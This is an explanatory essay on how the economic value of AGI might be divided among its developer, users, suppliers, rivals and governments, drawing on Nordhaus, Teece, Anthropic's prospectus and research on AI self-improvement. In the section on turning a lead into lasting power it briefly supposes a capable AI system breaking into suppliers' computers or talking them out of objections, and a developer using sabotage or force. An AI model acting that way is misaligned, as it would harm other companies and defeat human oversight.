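# Who would profit from AGI: the developer's share, its protection, and whether free distribution can pay

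## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies are spending heavily to try to build one. Would the developer, meaning the company or group that builds the system, keep most of the system's value and protect it from copiers, thieves and governments? Could the developer make money from AGI while giving it away?

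Suppose a company finishes a system that can do most office work. It answers the mail, keeps the accounts, drafts contracts and writes software. The company now has to decide what to do with it.

The developer could sell access to its model. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run it. A company that sells access keeps the weights to itself and charges customers for the model's answers. A model sold this way is called closed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, works this way. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, counted in tokens (the small units of data that a model processes), and a smaller part comes from subscriptions.

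The developer could also sell nothing and use the system itself. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that picks stocks well. Its owner might reasonably keep the model private and make the trades itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something similar in 2019, when he said that the company would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. This approach is harder with office work. A developer that wanted the profits of automated accounting without selling the automation would have to become an accounting firm. To do the same in insurance and law, it would have to become an insurer and a law firm too, each time without the customers and licences that existing firms have.

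Or it could publish the weights for anyone to download, usually under a licence. Such a model is called open-weight. Unlike a price, which the company can change later, this decision can't be fully reversed, because the company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Companies mix these options. OpenAI sells closed models and has published open ones, and the leading developers all use their own models to write code for their next ones.

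### Who can bargain for a share

The developer starts with the weights, a staff who know how to train more models, and perhaps the only system of its kind, but the other parties also have something to bargain with.

Chip makers and cloud firms supply the computing power that AI developers need. NVIDIA designs most of the advanced AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of them. Gertz and Kilcrease put NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, at 75% in its 2025 financial year. A developer that runs short of computing power pays more to get it quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's statement that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing under its multi-year contracts. Under those contracts, Anthropic has promised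 about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone.

Suppliers can also take a share of the profit by owning part of the developer. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among Anthropic's backers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for selling shares to the public, describes the holders of its non-voting stock as "primarily strategic business partners." The developer's share, as measured by the profit in its accounts, therefore includes some profit that belongs to the companies that sell it computing.

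Firms that build products on the model, for law offices or hospitals for example, have customers and specialised data. Their bargaining power depends on who can more easily switch. If a law office cannot do without the product, and the product works equally well with several models, the firm can play developers off against each other. If the office insists on a particular model and doesn't much care which product it comes in, the developer has the upper hand. Cheaper technology does not automatically benefit these firms. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) mathematically models a developer, the firms downstream of it and their customers. As computing costs fall in this model, the developer's profit and the benefit to customers always rise, but the downstream firms' profits fall until costs drop below a certain threshold, and only then rise. The modelled market is stylised,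 but the result is a reason not to treat "the AI industry" as one party with one interest.

Users can change suppliers. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, calls this "a configuration change" for a business that sends its requests to a model over the internet. That describes a small software company well enough, but it probably understates the work for a bank that has spent a year fitting its procedures around one system.

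The users' threat is credible because rivals offer a substitute. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Few of the 47 are near the frontier, so the count overstates the competition that a developer of AGI would face on the first day. The size of the overstatement depends on the lead, which is the time the next developer takes to match the first one's level of ability. A rival can cost the leader money without earning much itself, since most of what the leader loses may go to customers as lower prices.

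Governments can use the law to tax, grant or refuse permits for data centres, decide which countries may buy chips, and settle who is liable when a system causes harm. They are also large customers, and they have a monopoly on the use of force, which no other party can match by offering better terms.

### Surplus and appropriability

The surplus from an invention is what it is worth to everyone, less what it costs to make and run. Profit is the part of the surplus that the company keeps. Suppose a small firm would pay up to $50,000 a year for bookkeeping, the developer charges $5,000, and running the model for that customer (inference) costs $2,000. Leaving aside the cost of building the system, the surplus is $48,000. The customer gets $45,000 of it and the developer gets $3,000, or about 6%. As Garicano and Saa-Requejo put it, "willingness to pay is not the price," but much casual discussion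 of AGI profits starts from the $50,000.

Appropriability is economists' term for the share of an invention's value that the inventor can keep. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, says it depends on the nature of the technology and how well the law protects it. He calls the conditions "tight" where a technology is relatively easy to protect, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" where protection is almost impossible, as with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under given constraints. He thinks most inventions are nearer the loose end. Patents help with new drugs and simple mechanical devices, but competitors can often design around a patent cheaply.

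Where imitation is easy, a good deal of the profit goes to whoever controls the complements, the things people buy or use together with the invention. Teece's standard example is the British company EMI, which developed the CAT scanner, a machine that makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973, lost the lead to later entrants within six years, and had left the business by the eighth. Teece argues that an inventor also needs manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, which competitors may already have. For an AI model, the complements include computing power, hosting, and the products through which people use it.

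A good tax lawyer is expensive because there are few of them and training another takes years. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI capabilities, by contrast, can multiply at the cost of the computing power they run on, which removes the premium that scarce human skill earns. A second copy of the office-work system is as good as the first. The developer can therefore charge much more than running costs only if something other than skill is scarce. That could be the weights, as long as nobody else has them or an equivalent, or the computers, in which case the premium may well go to their owners.

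### A large share, a large sum, or enough to repay the cost

People who say that the builder of AGI will "capture the value" may mean that it will get most of the surplus, a very large amount of money, or only enough to repay what it spent. In the hypothetical division below, the office-work system yields $1 trillion a year in value, after the real costs of running it but before anyone has repaid the cost of development. Only the developer's line matters to the argument.

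| Party | Gain per year | Form it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | $700 billion | Work worth more to them than its price |
| Chip makers and cloud firms | $120 billion | Profit on computing |
| Firms that build on the model | $80 billion | Profit on their products |
| Governments | $60 billion | Taxes |
| Rivals | $20 billion | Profit on similar systems |
| Developer | $20 billion | Profit before repaying development |

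The developer gets 2% of the surplus, close to the share the economist William Nordhaus estimated for innovators across the American economy. That is nowhere near most of the surplus, but it amounts to $20 billion a year, more than all but a few companies in the world earn.

Whether it repays the cost depends on two numbers that the table leaves out, the cost of development and how long the income lasts. If $s$ is the developer's share, $V$ the yearly value, $T$ the number of years before competition removes the profit, and $C$ the cost of development, then, ignoring interest, the developer breaks even when

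$$s \times V \times T \ge C.$$

With a development cost of $60 billion, a 2% share pays it back in three years. If a rival catches up after one year and drives the price down to running costs, the developer needs 6%. Real costs may be higher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion for a single quarter, and $20 billion a year would not go far against bills of that size. (The comparison is rough, because those expenses include the cost of serving customers, which the table has already taken off.)

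A developer can also keep nearly all of the surplus and still not recover what it spent. If it kept its system secret and used it only to trade shares, it might hold on to 95% of the gains. But if those gains were $1 billion a year, it would have no prospect of recovering $60 billion.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. An investor needs to recover the cost with a return, and can be indifferent to who gets the other 98% of the value. Someone worried about private power should look first at the sum, since $20 billion a year buys a great deal of influence whatever the developer's share. The share matters most to people arguing about whether AGI would make everyone richer or mainly its owners. Garicano and Saa-Requejo separate the developers' share from their profitability. They expect competition to give most of the new value to users, but say explicitly that the developers may still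 turn a profit.

### What "protected" and "free" can mean

Protecting the system means preventing others from stealing its weights or copying it. A competitor may not need the weights to make a copy, because it can sign up as a customer and train its own, weaker model on the system's answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said that Chinese companies distilled their models in breach of their terms of service.

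Protecting the developer means keeping the company from seizure by a government and from ruinous liability for what the system does. American law on liability is unsettled. The statute that shields websites from responsibility for what their users post probably does not cover text that an AI system writes itself, according to legal scholarship that Gertz and Kilcrease cite. Protecting the developer is also separate from securing the model's weights against theft, and a company can have either protection without the other. Security against thieves does not stop a government from seizing the company, and a government that steps in to keep foreign spies away from the weights may end up controlling them. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to worry about theft, but someone may still sue it over what a stranger did with the model.

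"Free distribution" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean free copies, where the developer publishes the weights and users find the computers to run them. It can also mean free use, where the developer keeps the weights and answers questions without charge, as with a free chatbot. An extra copy costs the developer almost nothing, but publishing the weights lets any hosting company sell the same model. Each free answer uses computing power that the developer has to pay for, usually with revenue from advertising or from people who pay for more. That revenue can fall short. OpenAI's video app Sora was popular but failed because, according to Gertz and Kilcrease, the computing cost more than the service could earn. The history of free software such as Linux, which anyone may copy, is therefore relevant mainly to free copies, and the history of search engines mainly to free use.

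### Four views

Those who expect the developer to keep most of the gains usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI better. This could widen a small lead until no rival could offer a substitute. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement or lose to competitors. Those who expect users, rivals and suppliers to get most of the gains argue that the developer's customers can leave and that it cannot replace its suppliers. Others think that no government would leave such a system in private hands, and that the state would take control of it or a large part of the proceeds. A fourth view is that a developer could give AGI away and still prosper by selling the complements.

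## The case that the developer would keep most of the gains

A developer that sells bookkeeping for $5,000 a year to a firm that would have paid $50,000 leaves most of the gain with its customer. People who expect the developer to keep most of the gains think it could keep more by doing the work itself and charging for the result, or by using the system to build the next one and getting so far ahead that customers had no alternative. Some expect a year or two without competition to be enough to secure the developer's position permanently.

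### Using the system instead of selling it

A company that rents out an AI accountant shares the profit with the accounting firm that rents it. If the company ran the accounting firm itself, it would keep all the profit. Its model would also be harder to copy, since rivals can only distil a model whose answers they can see.

The possible uses of AGI differ mainly in what else they require. Trading shares requires little besides capital, but the returns fall as the sums grow, because a trader profits from other people's mistakes and large trades move prices against the trader.

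Research looks more promising. An AI system might find a useful drug in weeks, while trials in people usually take years. A one-year lead could still be enough, because the developer only has to stay ahead until it has found the drug and filed for a patent, which normally runs for twenty years from the filing date. Drugs are also among the few inventions that patents protect well, as Teece observed. But American law recognises only human inventors, so a person would have to contribute enough to count as one. A rival that caught up a year later could also look for a different molecule that treats the same disease. And the developer would need laboratories, trial sites and permits, or a drug company willing to provide them for a share.

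Anthropic had enough money in mid-2026 to buy a large insurer or drug maker. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, counts $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the company. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

A hypothetical example can show whether a developer would earn more by running firms than by selling to them. Suppose a developer has enough computing power under contract to run the equivalent of one million office workers for a year. This costs $5,000 per worker, whether or not the worker is used. The developer can sell the workers' time to existing accounting firms or open its own. Either way, the firm spends another $20,000 on each worker it uses, for insurance, sales staff and the people who sign the accounts. Clients currently pay $50,000 for the accounts that one worker produces in a year.

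Let $N$ be the number of workers, $u$ the share of them with paying work, $v$ the price of a year's finished accounts, $k$ the firm's other costs per worker in use, and $r$ the computing cost. The developer's yearly profit from its own firms is then

$$N\,[\,u(v-k)-r\,].$$

| Situation | Sell the labour | Own firms, half the workers busy | Own firms, all workers busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival: labour sells for $30,000, accounts for $50,000 | $25 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
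| Rival has cut labour to $6,000, accounts still sell for $50,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| Rival has cut labour to $6,000, accounts have fallen to $26,000 | $1 billion | $2 billion loss | $1 billion |

With no rival, the developer gains nothing by becoming an accountant. Existing firms would pay up to $30,000 for a worker, which is all that remains of the $50,000 after their other costs, and they already have the clients. (A developer that couldn't charge that much, perhaps because it had to offer every customer the same price, would have more reason to open its own firms.)

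In-house use is clearly more profitable only in the middle row. In that case, a rival has driven the price of AI labour down to $6,000, but most accounting firms have been slow to adopt it and clients still pay the old price. The developer then earns more by running its own firms than by selling the labour, as long as more than 20% of its workers are busy. Once the established firms have adopted cheap AI labour, competition brings the price of accounts down to the firms' costs, $26,000. The developer's own firms then earn no more than it would make by selling the labour, and they lose money if half the workers sit idle. The developer could sell the idle workers' time, but it would be supplying its own competitors.

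So the result depends on whether the developer's new firms can find clients and obtain licences before the old firms change how they work. A better model doesn't obviously help a new firm find clients or obtain licences. Anthropic mostly sells access to its models, and Kedrosky notes that its metered revenue is exposed to falling token prices.

### Self-improvement and the lead

The leading developers already run one business in-house, AI research, and it needs no outside clients. A model writes training code, runs experiments and finds changes that work. The developer uses those changes to train a better model, which then does the same job faster or better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses "closing the loop" for a future stage at which AI agents can build and train models themselves. It said in June 2026 that the company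 had not reached that stage.

They did report a good deal of progress towards it. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They conceded that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On a standard exercise in speeding up the code that trains a small model, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

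Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

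Claude remained weakest at choosing which problem to work on. To test its judgement, the company collected 129 moments at which a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what to do next. Its best model in April 2026 beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because the test used only poor choices and another copy of Claude judged the answers, the improvement is more informative than the 64% figure itself. The authors argue that inspiration matters less than people suppose, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

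Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is well short of eight times. The two figures cover different periods, but a gap is also to be expected if AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if half the time needed to develop a model goes on waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half eight times faster, development as a whole speeds up by a factor of only $1/(0.5+0.5/8)$, or about 1.8.

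For the developer's profits, the speed of the loop matters less than its effect on the lead. Let $A$ be a system's ability at AI research, and suppose it improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=aA^{p},$$

where $a$ is a constant and $p$ measures how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. A rival follows the same path six months behind. If $p=1$, growth is exponential and the leader's ability stays a fixed multiple of the rival's. If $p$ is below 1, the multiple shrinks towards one. If $p$ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and the multiple rises. With $p=2$, ability heads for infinity at a definite date, though in practice chips or electricity would run out first. A year before that date the leader is 1.5 times as able as its rival, and five weeks before it, six times.

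Yet the rival still reaches each level of ability six months after the leader. In accounting, this could wipe out the leader's profit, because once both systems keep accounts well, a client has little reason to pay extra for the one that is six times better at AI research. In trading or computer hacking, where gains depend on beating an opponent, the same gap might be worth a great deal. Customers do currently pay for the newest ability. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue. That helps whoever is ahead, but it also suggests that a model soon loses its earning power.

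The lead itself would lengthen only if the leader had something its rival couldn't get. The most likely candidate is computing power, bought with the profits of being ahead. But Anthropic lists chip production, electricity grids and the links between computers as possible limits on progress, and even a rich customer has to wait for a new power line to be built. Some people think self-improvement would eventually make rival systems nearly identical, which would leave the leader without any premium.

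Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed on October 26, as a plan to close the loop or lose to rivals. Such a plan is weaker evidence that the developer would keep most of the gains than it first appears. Whoever closes the loop might take the market, but if several companies close it within months of each other, each will have spent heavily just to stay level, much as airlines all had to buy jets. In either case, a company would tell its investors that it must not fail.

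A week later Anthropic amended the prospectus, which now warns that future models may "imminently" meet the company's own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI," according to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026). The company has not judged that any current model meets this definition. It also does not expect that Claude could safely design and build successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision, and it is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. Supervision could limit the profit from having models build their successors. If human review becomes the slowest step, a company that insists on it will fall behind a rival that doesn't, unless skipping review causes the rival serious problems.

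Anthropic also admits in the amended risk factors that it has in the past been slow to notice that its own research had sped up a lot. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduces the passage in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) and adds the sceptics' point that a prospectus is partly advertising. That point is fair, although this admission is unflattering to Anthropic.

### The world's wage bill

A developer whose system replaces workers competes for what businesses spend on labour, which is far more than the spending on software that most software companies compete for. The world produces goods and services worth somewhat more than $110 trillion a year, and the International Labour Organization estimates that a little over half of that, or roughly $60 trillion, goes to labour. AGI would do intellectual work but not physical work such as bricklaying, so it could replace only part of that labour.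 But 1% of even half of the $60 trillion is about $300 billion a year.

At this scale, a developer could justify an enormous valuation with a small share. The financial data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, would justify a valuation of $965 billion. The upper revenue figure is less than 1% of the wage bill. That is a much lower bar than the one set by the commentator Gruber (2026), who argues in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that buying the company's shares makes sense only if it is about to win a race to a superintelligence that takes over the world.

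The wage bill is a flawed measure of the market because it is calculated at today's wages. Suppose AI cuts the price of legal work by 90% and people buy five times as much. Total spending on legal work then falls by half, and the developer is competing for a share of the smaller sum. Spending rises only if people buy more than ten times as much. This may well happen with research or software, where there always seems to be more worth doing, but it is harder to imagine for tax returns. Keeping the work in-house doesn't prevent the fall in price if the developer's own firms produce far more of it than anyone did before.

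Some economic models assume that the owner of the AI collects a large and lasting profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates a country in which AI and robots take over work, to compare ways of taxing the proceeds. Robots earn an ordinary competitive return in the simulation because firms can always build more of them. AI earns its owner a rent, meaning income above the ordinary return, which users pay as a licence fee. Most of the simulations set this rent at a fixed share of the value that intellectual work adds, which comes to about an eighth of the country's output. In others, the rent rises with automation to a quarter of output, and in the extreme it approaches half.

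An eighth of American output would be nearly $4 trillion a year. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to CNBC, as quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

Wossnig calls the eighth a minimum and gives two reasons to expect more. As the technology becomes essential and the market concentrates in fewer hands, its owner can charge a higher markup. And as AI takes over whole jobs instead of assisting people, more of total output passes through it. Both reasons are plausible, but they support an assumption put into the simulation. The simulation has no competing AI suppliers who might undercut one another, so it can only show what follows if the rent survives competition. In a country that imports its AI, for instance, foreigners end up owning about 70% of the capital with the smaller rent, and nearly all of it when the rent rises.

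The claim that the market will concentrate needs the most support. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, expects otherwise. He argues that markets tend to produce one dominant company when growth takes little capital and each new user makes the product more useful to the others. AI takes a lot of capital, so it is more like cloud computing, where three companies each hold more than a tenth of the market. Three sellers might still keep prices well above costs, but they would have to divide the profit.

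Investors' models rest on a similar assumption. PitchBook estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter, within the range its valuation requires, but the margin has to hold until 2030 while revenue grows. If it drops below 35%, the company's estimated fair value falls by 70% to 81%.

### From a short monopoly to lasting power

Even a developer that expects rivals to catch up might use its lead to make catching up pointless. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. A developer with that advantage could stop rival projects by sabotage, force or the threat of force, so competition would not lower its prices. A milder, commercial strategy would be to spend a year or two of monopoly profit on things that stay scarce after the monopoly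 ends, such as power stations, chip factories, patents and political allies.

The leader may not need to hold back its rivals if it grows fast enough. Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought in 2025, argued that one country could outgrow the rest of the world after AGI if growth kept accelerating. As with research ability, when growth accelerates, a leader that stays the same amount of time ahead pulls further ahead in size.

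An actor that produces 1% of world output and doubles its production every year, while everyone else grows by 3%, would have to keep that lead for about seven years to match everyone else combined. If its rivals also began doubling after one year, it would have reached only about 2% by then. A short lead therefore brings dominance only if growth is much faster than yearly doubling or the leader holds the others back. Producing that much also requires mines, machinery and electricity. Other people own most of these at the start, and they can raise their prices or refuse to sell.

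A company is in a weaker position than a country here, because it has no territory and often doesn't own its computers. Tsai quotes The Register's observation that much of Anthropic's computing power depends on companies that also compete with it. If one of them believed that Anthropic was about to become too strong to challenge, it would have a strong reason to look for a pretext to get out of the contract.

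Believers in a decisive advantage would reasonably answer that the suppliers might not find out in time. If Anthropic was late to notice an acceleration in its own research, outsiders who see only the released models could be later still. A system capable enough to give a decisive advantage might also be able to break into its suppliers' computers or talk them out of their objections. But a company that hides its best system gives up the revenue from selling it while still paying for computing.

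If a developer did gain lasting power, its investors would not necessarily benefit. According to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, a company controlled by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders, through a special share that carries no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Ordinary shareholders would therefore have few ways to make the company pay a dividend, even if it became extremely rich.

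## The case that users, rivals and suppliers would get most of the gains

William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices. People who expect the developer of AGI to keep only a small share of the gains think AI will follow the same pattern. They also point out that customers can change models easily, that a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, and that self-improvement might make competing systems almost identical.

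### Where the 2% comes from

Nordhaus worked from productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming, rather than from the accounts of individual inventors. When companies find cheaper ways to make things and keep the saving, their profits rise and prices barely move. Prices fall along with costs if competition stops companies from keeping the saving.

He looked only for profit above the normal return on investment and risk, which economists call Schumpeterian profit after Joseph Schumpeter. A company that earns none may still have recovered its investment and earned an ordinary return.

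According to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, innovators captured about 7% of the surplus in the first year. Their extra profits then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and competitors imitated the product or released a better one.

To see how these two numbers lead to 2.2%, take an invention that is worth $V$ in its first year, and let that value grow at a yearly rate $g$. Its maker keeps a fraction $a$ at first and loses hold of it at rate $d$, so after $t$ years it keeps $a e^{-dt}$ of that year's value. Investors discount later income at rate $r$, which must be higher than $g$ for the sums to be finite. Everything the invention will ever yield is then worth

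$$\int_0^\infty V e^{-(r-g)t}\,dt=\frac{V}{r-g},$$

and the maker's part is worth

$$\int_0^\infty aV e^{-(r-g+d)t}\,dt=\frac{aV}{r-g+d}.$$

Dividing the maker's part by the whole gives its share,

$$\frac{a(r-g)}{r-g+d}.$$

With $a$ at 7% and $d$ at 20%, the maker's share is 2.2% if $r$ is about nine percentage points above $g$ (for example, $r$ at 10% and $g$ at 1%). An invention worth $1 billion a year is then worth $11.1 billion in total, of which the maker gets $241 million. If the value grew by 5% a year instead of 1%, the maker would get more money, $280 million, but its share would drop to 1.4%, because more of the value would arrive after the portion it captures had shrunk. Even a maker that captured all the value in the first year would end up with only 31% of the total if that portion then fell by 20% a year.

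Nordhaus's own equation describes a whole economy instead of a single invention. If productivity improves by $h$ a year, innovators earn $ah$ of sales from this year's improvements and progressively less from older ones, for a total of roughly $ah/d$. In his illustration, $h$ is 2%, $a$ is 50% and $d$ is 10%, so these profits should be 10% of sales. (The NBER summary puts them at 2%, which must be a slip, because it also says they are half of the return to capital, which is 20% of sales in the example.) If $a$ is 7% and $d$ is 20%, as estimated, and capital is worth twice a year's output, as in the illustration, productivity growth of 1.1% a year reproduces his result that these profits came to 0.19% of the value of capital. That growth rate is believable for the period, so the figures are consistent.

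Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, used an estimate of the share of surplus that companies have historically captured to explain the technology bubble of the 1990s. Suppose computing, software and telecommunications make up 5% of the economy, and their productivity growth rises from 5% to 15% a year. If companies could keep 90% of the resulting surplus, their shares would gain about $6 trillion in value, close to their actual gain between 1995 and 2000. At the historical rate of capture, they would gain $400 billion. The paper compares the investors to alchemists who expect gold to stay scarce once they know how to make it.

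The 2.2% average covers very different cases. Nobody keeps much of the gain from better weather forecasting, because the knowledge is public, while a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of the gain from a new medicine. A few companies could have kept half of the gain from their inventions without raising the average above 2.2%. The average also covers mostly gradual improvements made by human researchers, and few of those improvements helped their owner make the next one as a self-improving AI might. About 2% is a sensible first guess for an invention when nothing else is known about it, but it is a poor basis for a confident forecast about AGI.

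### Why latecomers often do better than the inventor

Nordhaus's data cover whole industries, so they include imitators' profits as well as inventors'. The inventing firm itself may have kept less than 2.2%. Teece's 1986 account is about which producers get the money.

In a new industry, several designs usually compete and price matters little. Eventually most buyers settle on one design, and competition moves to price. If that design is easy to copy, an imitator that already has the complements can overtake the inventor.

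Only specialised complements, which take time and money to build and have little other use, give their owners this kind of bargaining power. A company that invents a running shoe, by contrast, can have it made in many factories, because the equipment is general-purpose. Teece thinks that if existing firms had a complete monopoly over the specialised assets an invention needed, and the inventor couldn't prevent copying, those firms could conceivably take all the profit.

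EMI's scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so hospitals needed training, support and servicing. EMI could not provide these or easily hire others to do so, and it was slow to realise how much they mattered. Competitors could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, but by then the competitors were established.

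General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for servicing it well. GE began taking orders in 1976, three years after EMI's American launch. In 1977 the US government began requiring approval for purchases of expensive hospital equipment, which severely cut the market just as competitors arrived. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention. The same year, the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by Thorn, another British company, which later sold the scanner business to GE.

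Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue instead that EMI failed because it put all its revenue from the scanner back into staying ahead. Teece thinks a partnership with a company such as Siemens could probably have solved EMI's problem, but a race in which anyone who stops spending falls behind has no such easy remedy. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016.

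AGI could do a good deal of its own sales and support, whereas EMI couldn't use its scanners to train hospital staff or answer customers' questions. But AGI could not provide its own chips or a hospital's legal authority to treat patients, at least not quickly.

Inventions with many uses seem to be particularly hard to profit from. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, writes that the pioneers of such technologies typically extract "only a tiny fraction of the value," and says AI might be one of these technologies. Much of the value comes from later inventions in other industries, which the pioneer doesn't own. For example, the economic historian Gary Hawke calculated that railways saved Britain between 7% and 11% of its national income in 1865.

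Companies that built earlier industries requiring huge investment often did badly. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, compares AI with six such industries, including railways, electricity and aviation. American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year on capital up to 1860, while there was more traffic than track, but many went bankrupt after capacity caught up. In telecommunications, the building boom of the late 1990s ended in a crash that erased about $2 trillion in stock market value. The cause of the poor returns is disputed. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the low profits of railroads, electricity and telephone companies mainly to regulation. If that is right, the history is weaker evidence about what an unregulated AI developer could charge.

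### Customers who can leave

Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that most very profitable software companies had network effects. People stay on Facebook, for example, because their friends are there. But a company that sends its contracts to a language model gains nothing from the model's other customers, and can quickly switch to another model.

Cheap open-weight models also limit what the leading developers can charge. In May 2026, MiniMax M2.5, the most widely used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. The two economists think many customers would move to the cheaper models if the leaders raised their prices significantly. This assumes the cheaper models are good enough for the work. A commenter on their essay replied that Chinese open models were falling further behind in independent tests, which would give the leaders more room to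 raise prices.

Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes the economist's argument that easy switching has forced companies to pass their gains on to users. The price of output of the quality of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in about three years. A monthly subscription still costs $20 and now buys a much better model. This is good evidence that users have gained, but weaker evidence about developers' profits, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen too.

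The best data on switching suggest that customers are less willing to move to cheaper models than the argument assumes. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of models. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet they consistently handled less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Buyers evidently got, or thought they got, something from the closed models that the tests didn't measure.

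Customers there did switch, but mostly to newer models. The leading model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest market share at some point in 2025. The average price paid per token stayed roughly constant even as the price of a given level of ability collapsed. A developer can apparently charge a good price as long as it keeps releasing better models.

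OpenRouter probably makes switching look more common than it is, since people use it because it makes switching easy. Among the firms in the study, more than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work. But a company that relies on one model this month may have chosen it because it was the best available, and may choose another next month.

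Developers might still gain from learning by use. As more people searched with Google, the company learned which results were useful. This helped it improve its search, which attracted more people. The AI developer with the most customers could similarly collect the most evidence of where its model fails. Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company ends up serving everyone. Salib (2026), in an essay for the *Minnesota Law Review*, describes this argument as one of their main reasons, but he disagrees that AI is a natural monopoly.

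Garicano and Saa-Requejo are less dismissive and think the process might work for coding, where a developer can see whether a program runs. In other fields, they point out, the most useful data usually sit on the customer's servers, and corporate contracts tend to forbid the developer from training on that data. Google's lead over Microsoft in number of searches was also much larger than the leading AI developers' lead over open models in usage.

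Those contracts may not protect the other customers for long. Narayanan and Kapur note that a developer might need only one company in each industry to trade its data for a discount. A large insurer's records of how its staff settle claims could improve the model that its competitors buy, even if those competitors had all refused to share their own records.

### Chips, memory and the price of scarcity

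The developer also depends on suppliers that it can't easily replace. Capacity on TSMC's N3 process, one of its most advanced, has become tight. AI chips took up 9% of N3 output in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projected in March 2026 that they would take up 60% that year and 90% in 2027. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory that these chips need. NVIDIA and the large cloud firms have multi-year contracts with TSMC and the memory makers, and a newcomer could not get similar ones in a reasonable time.

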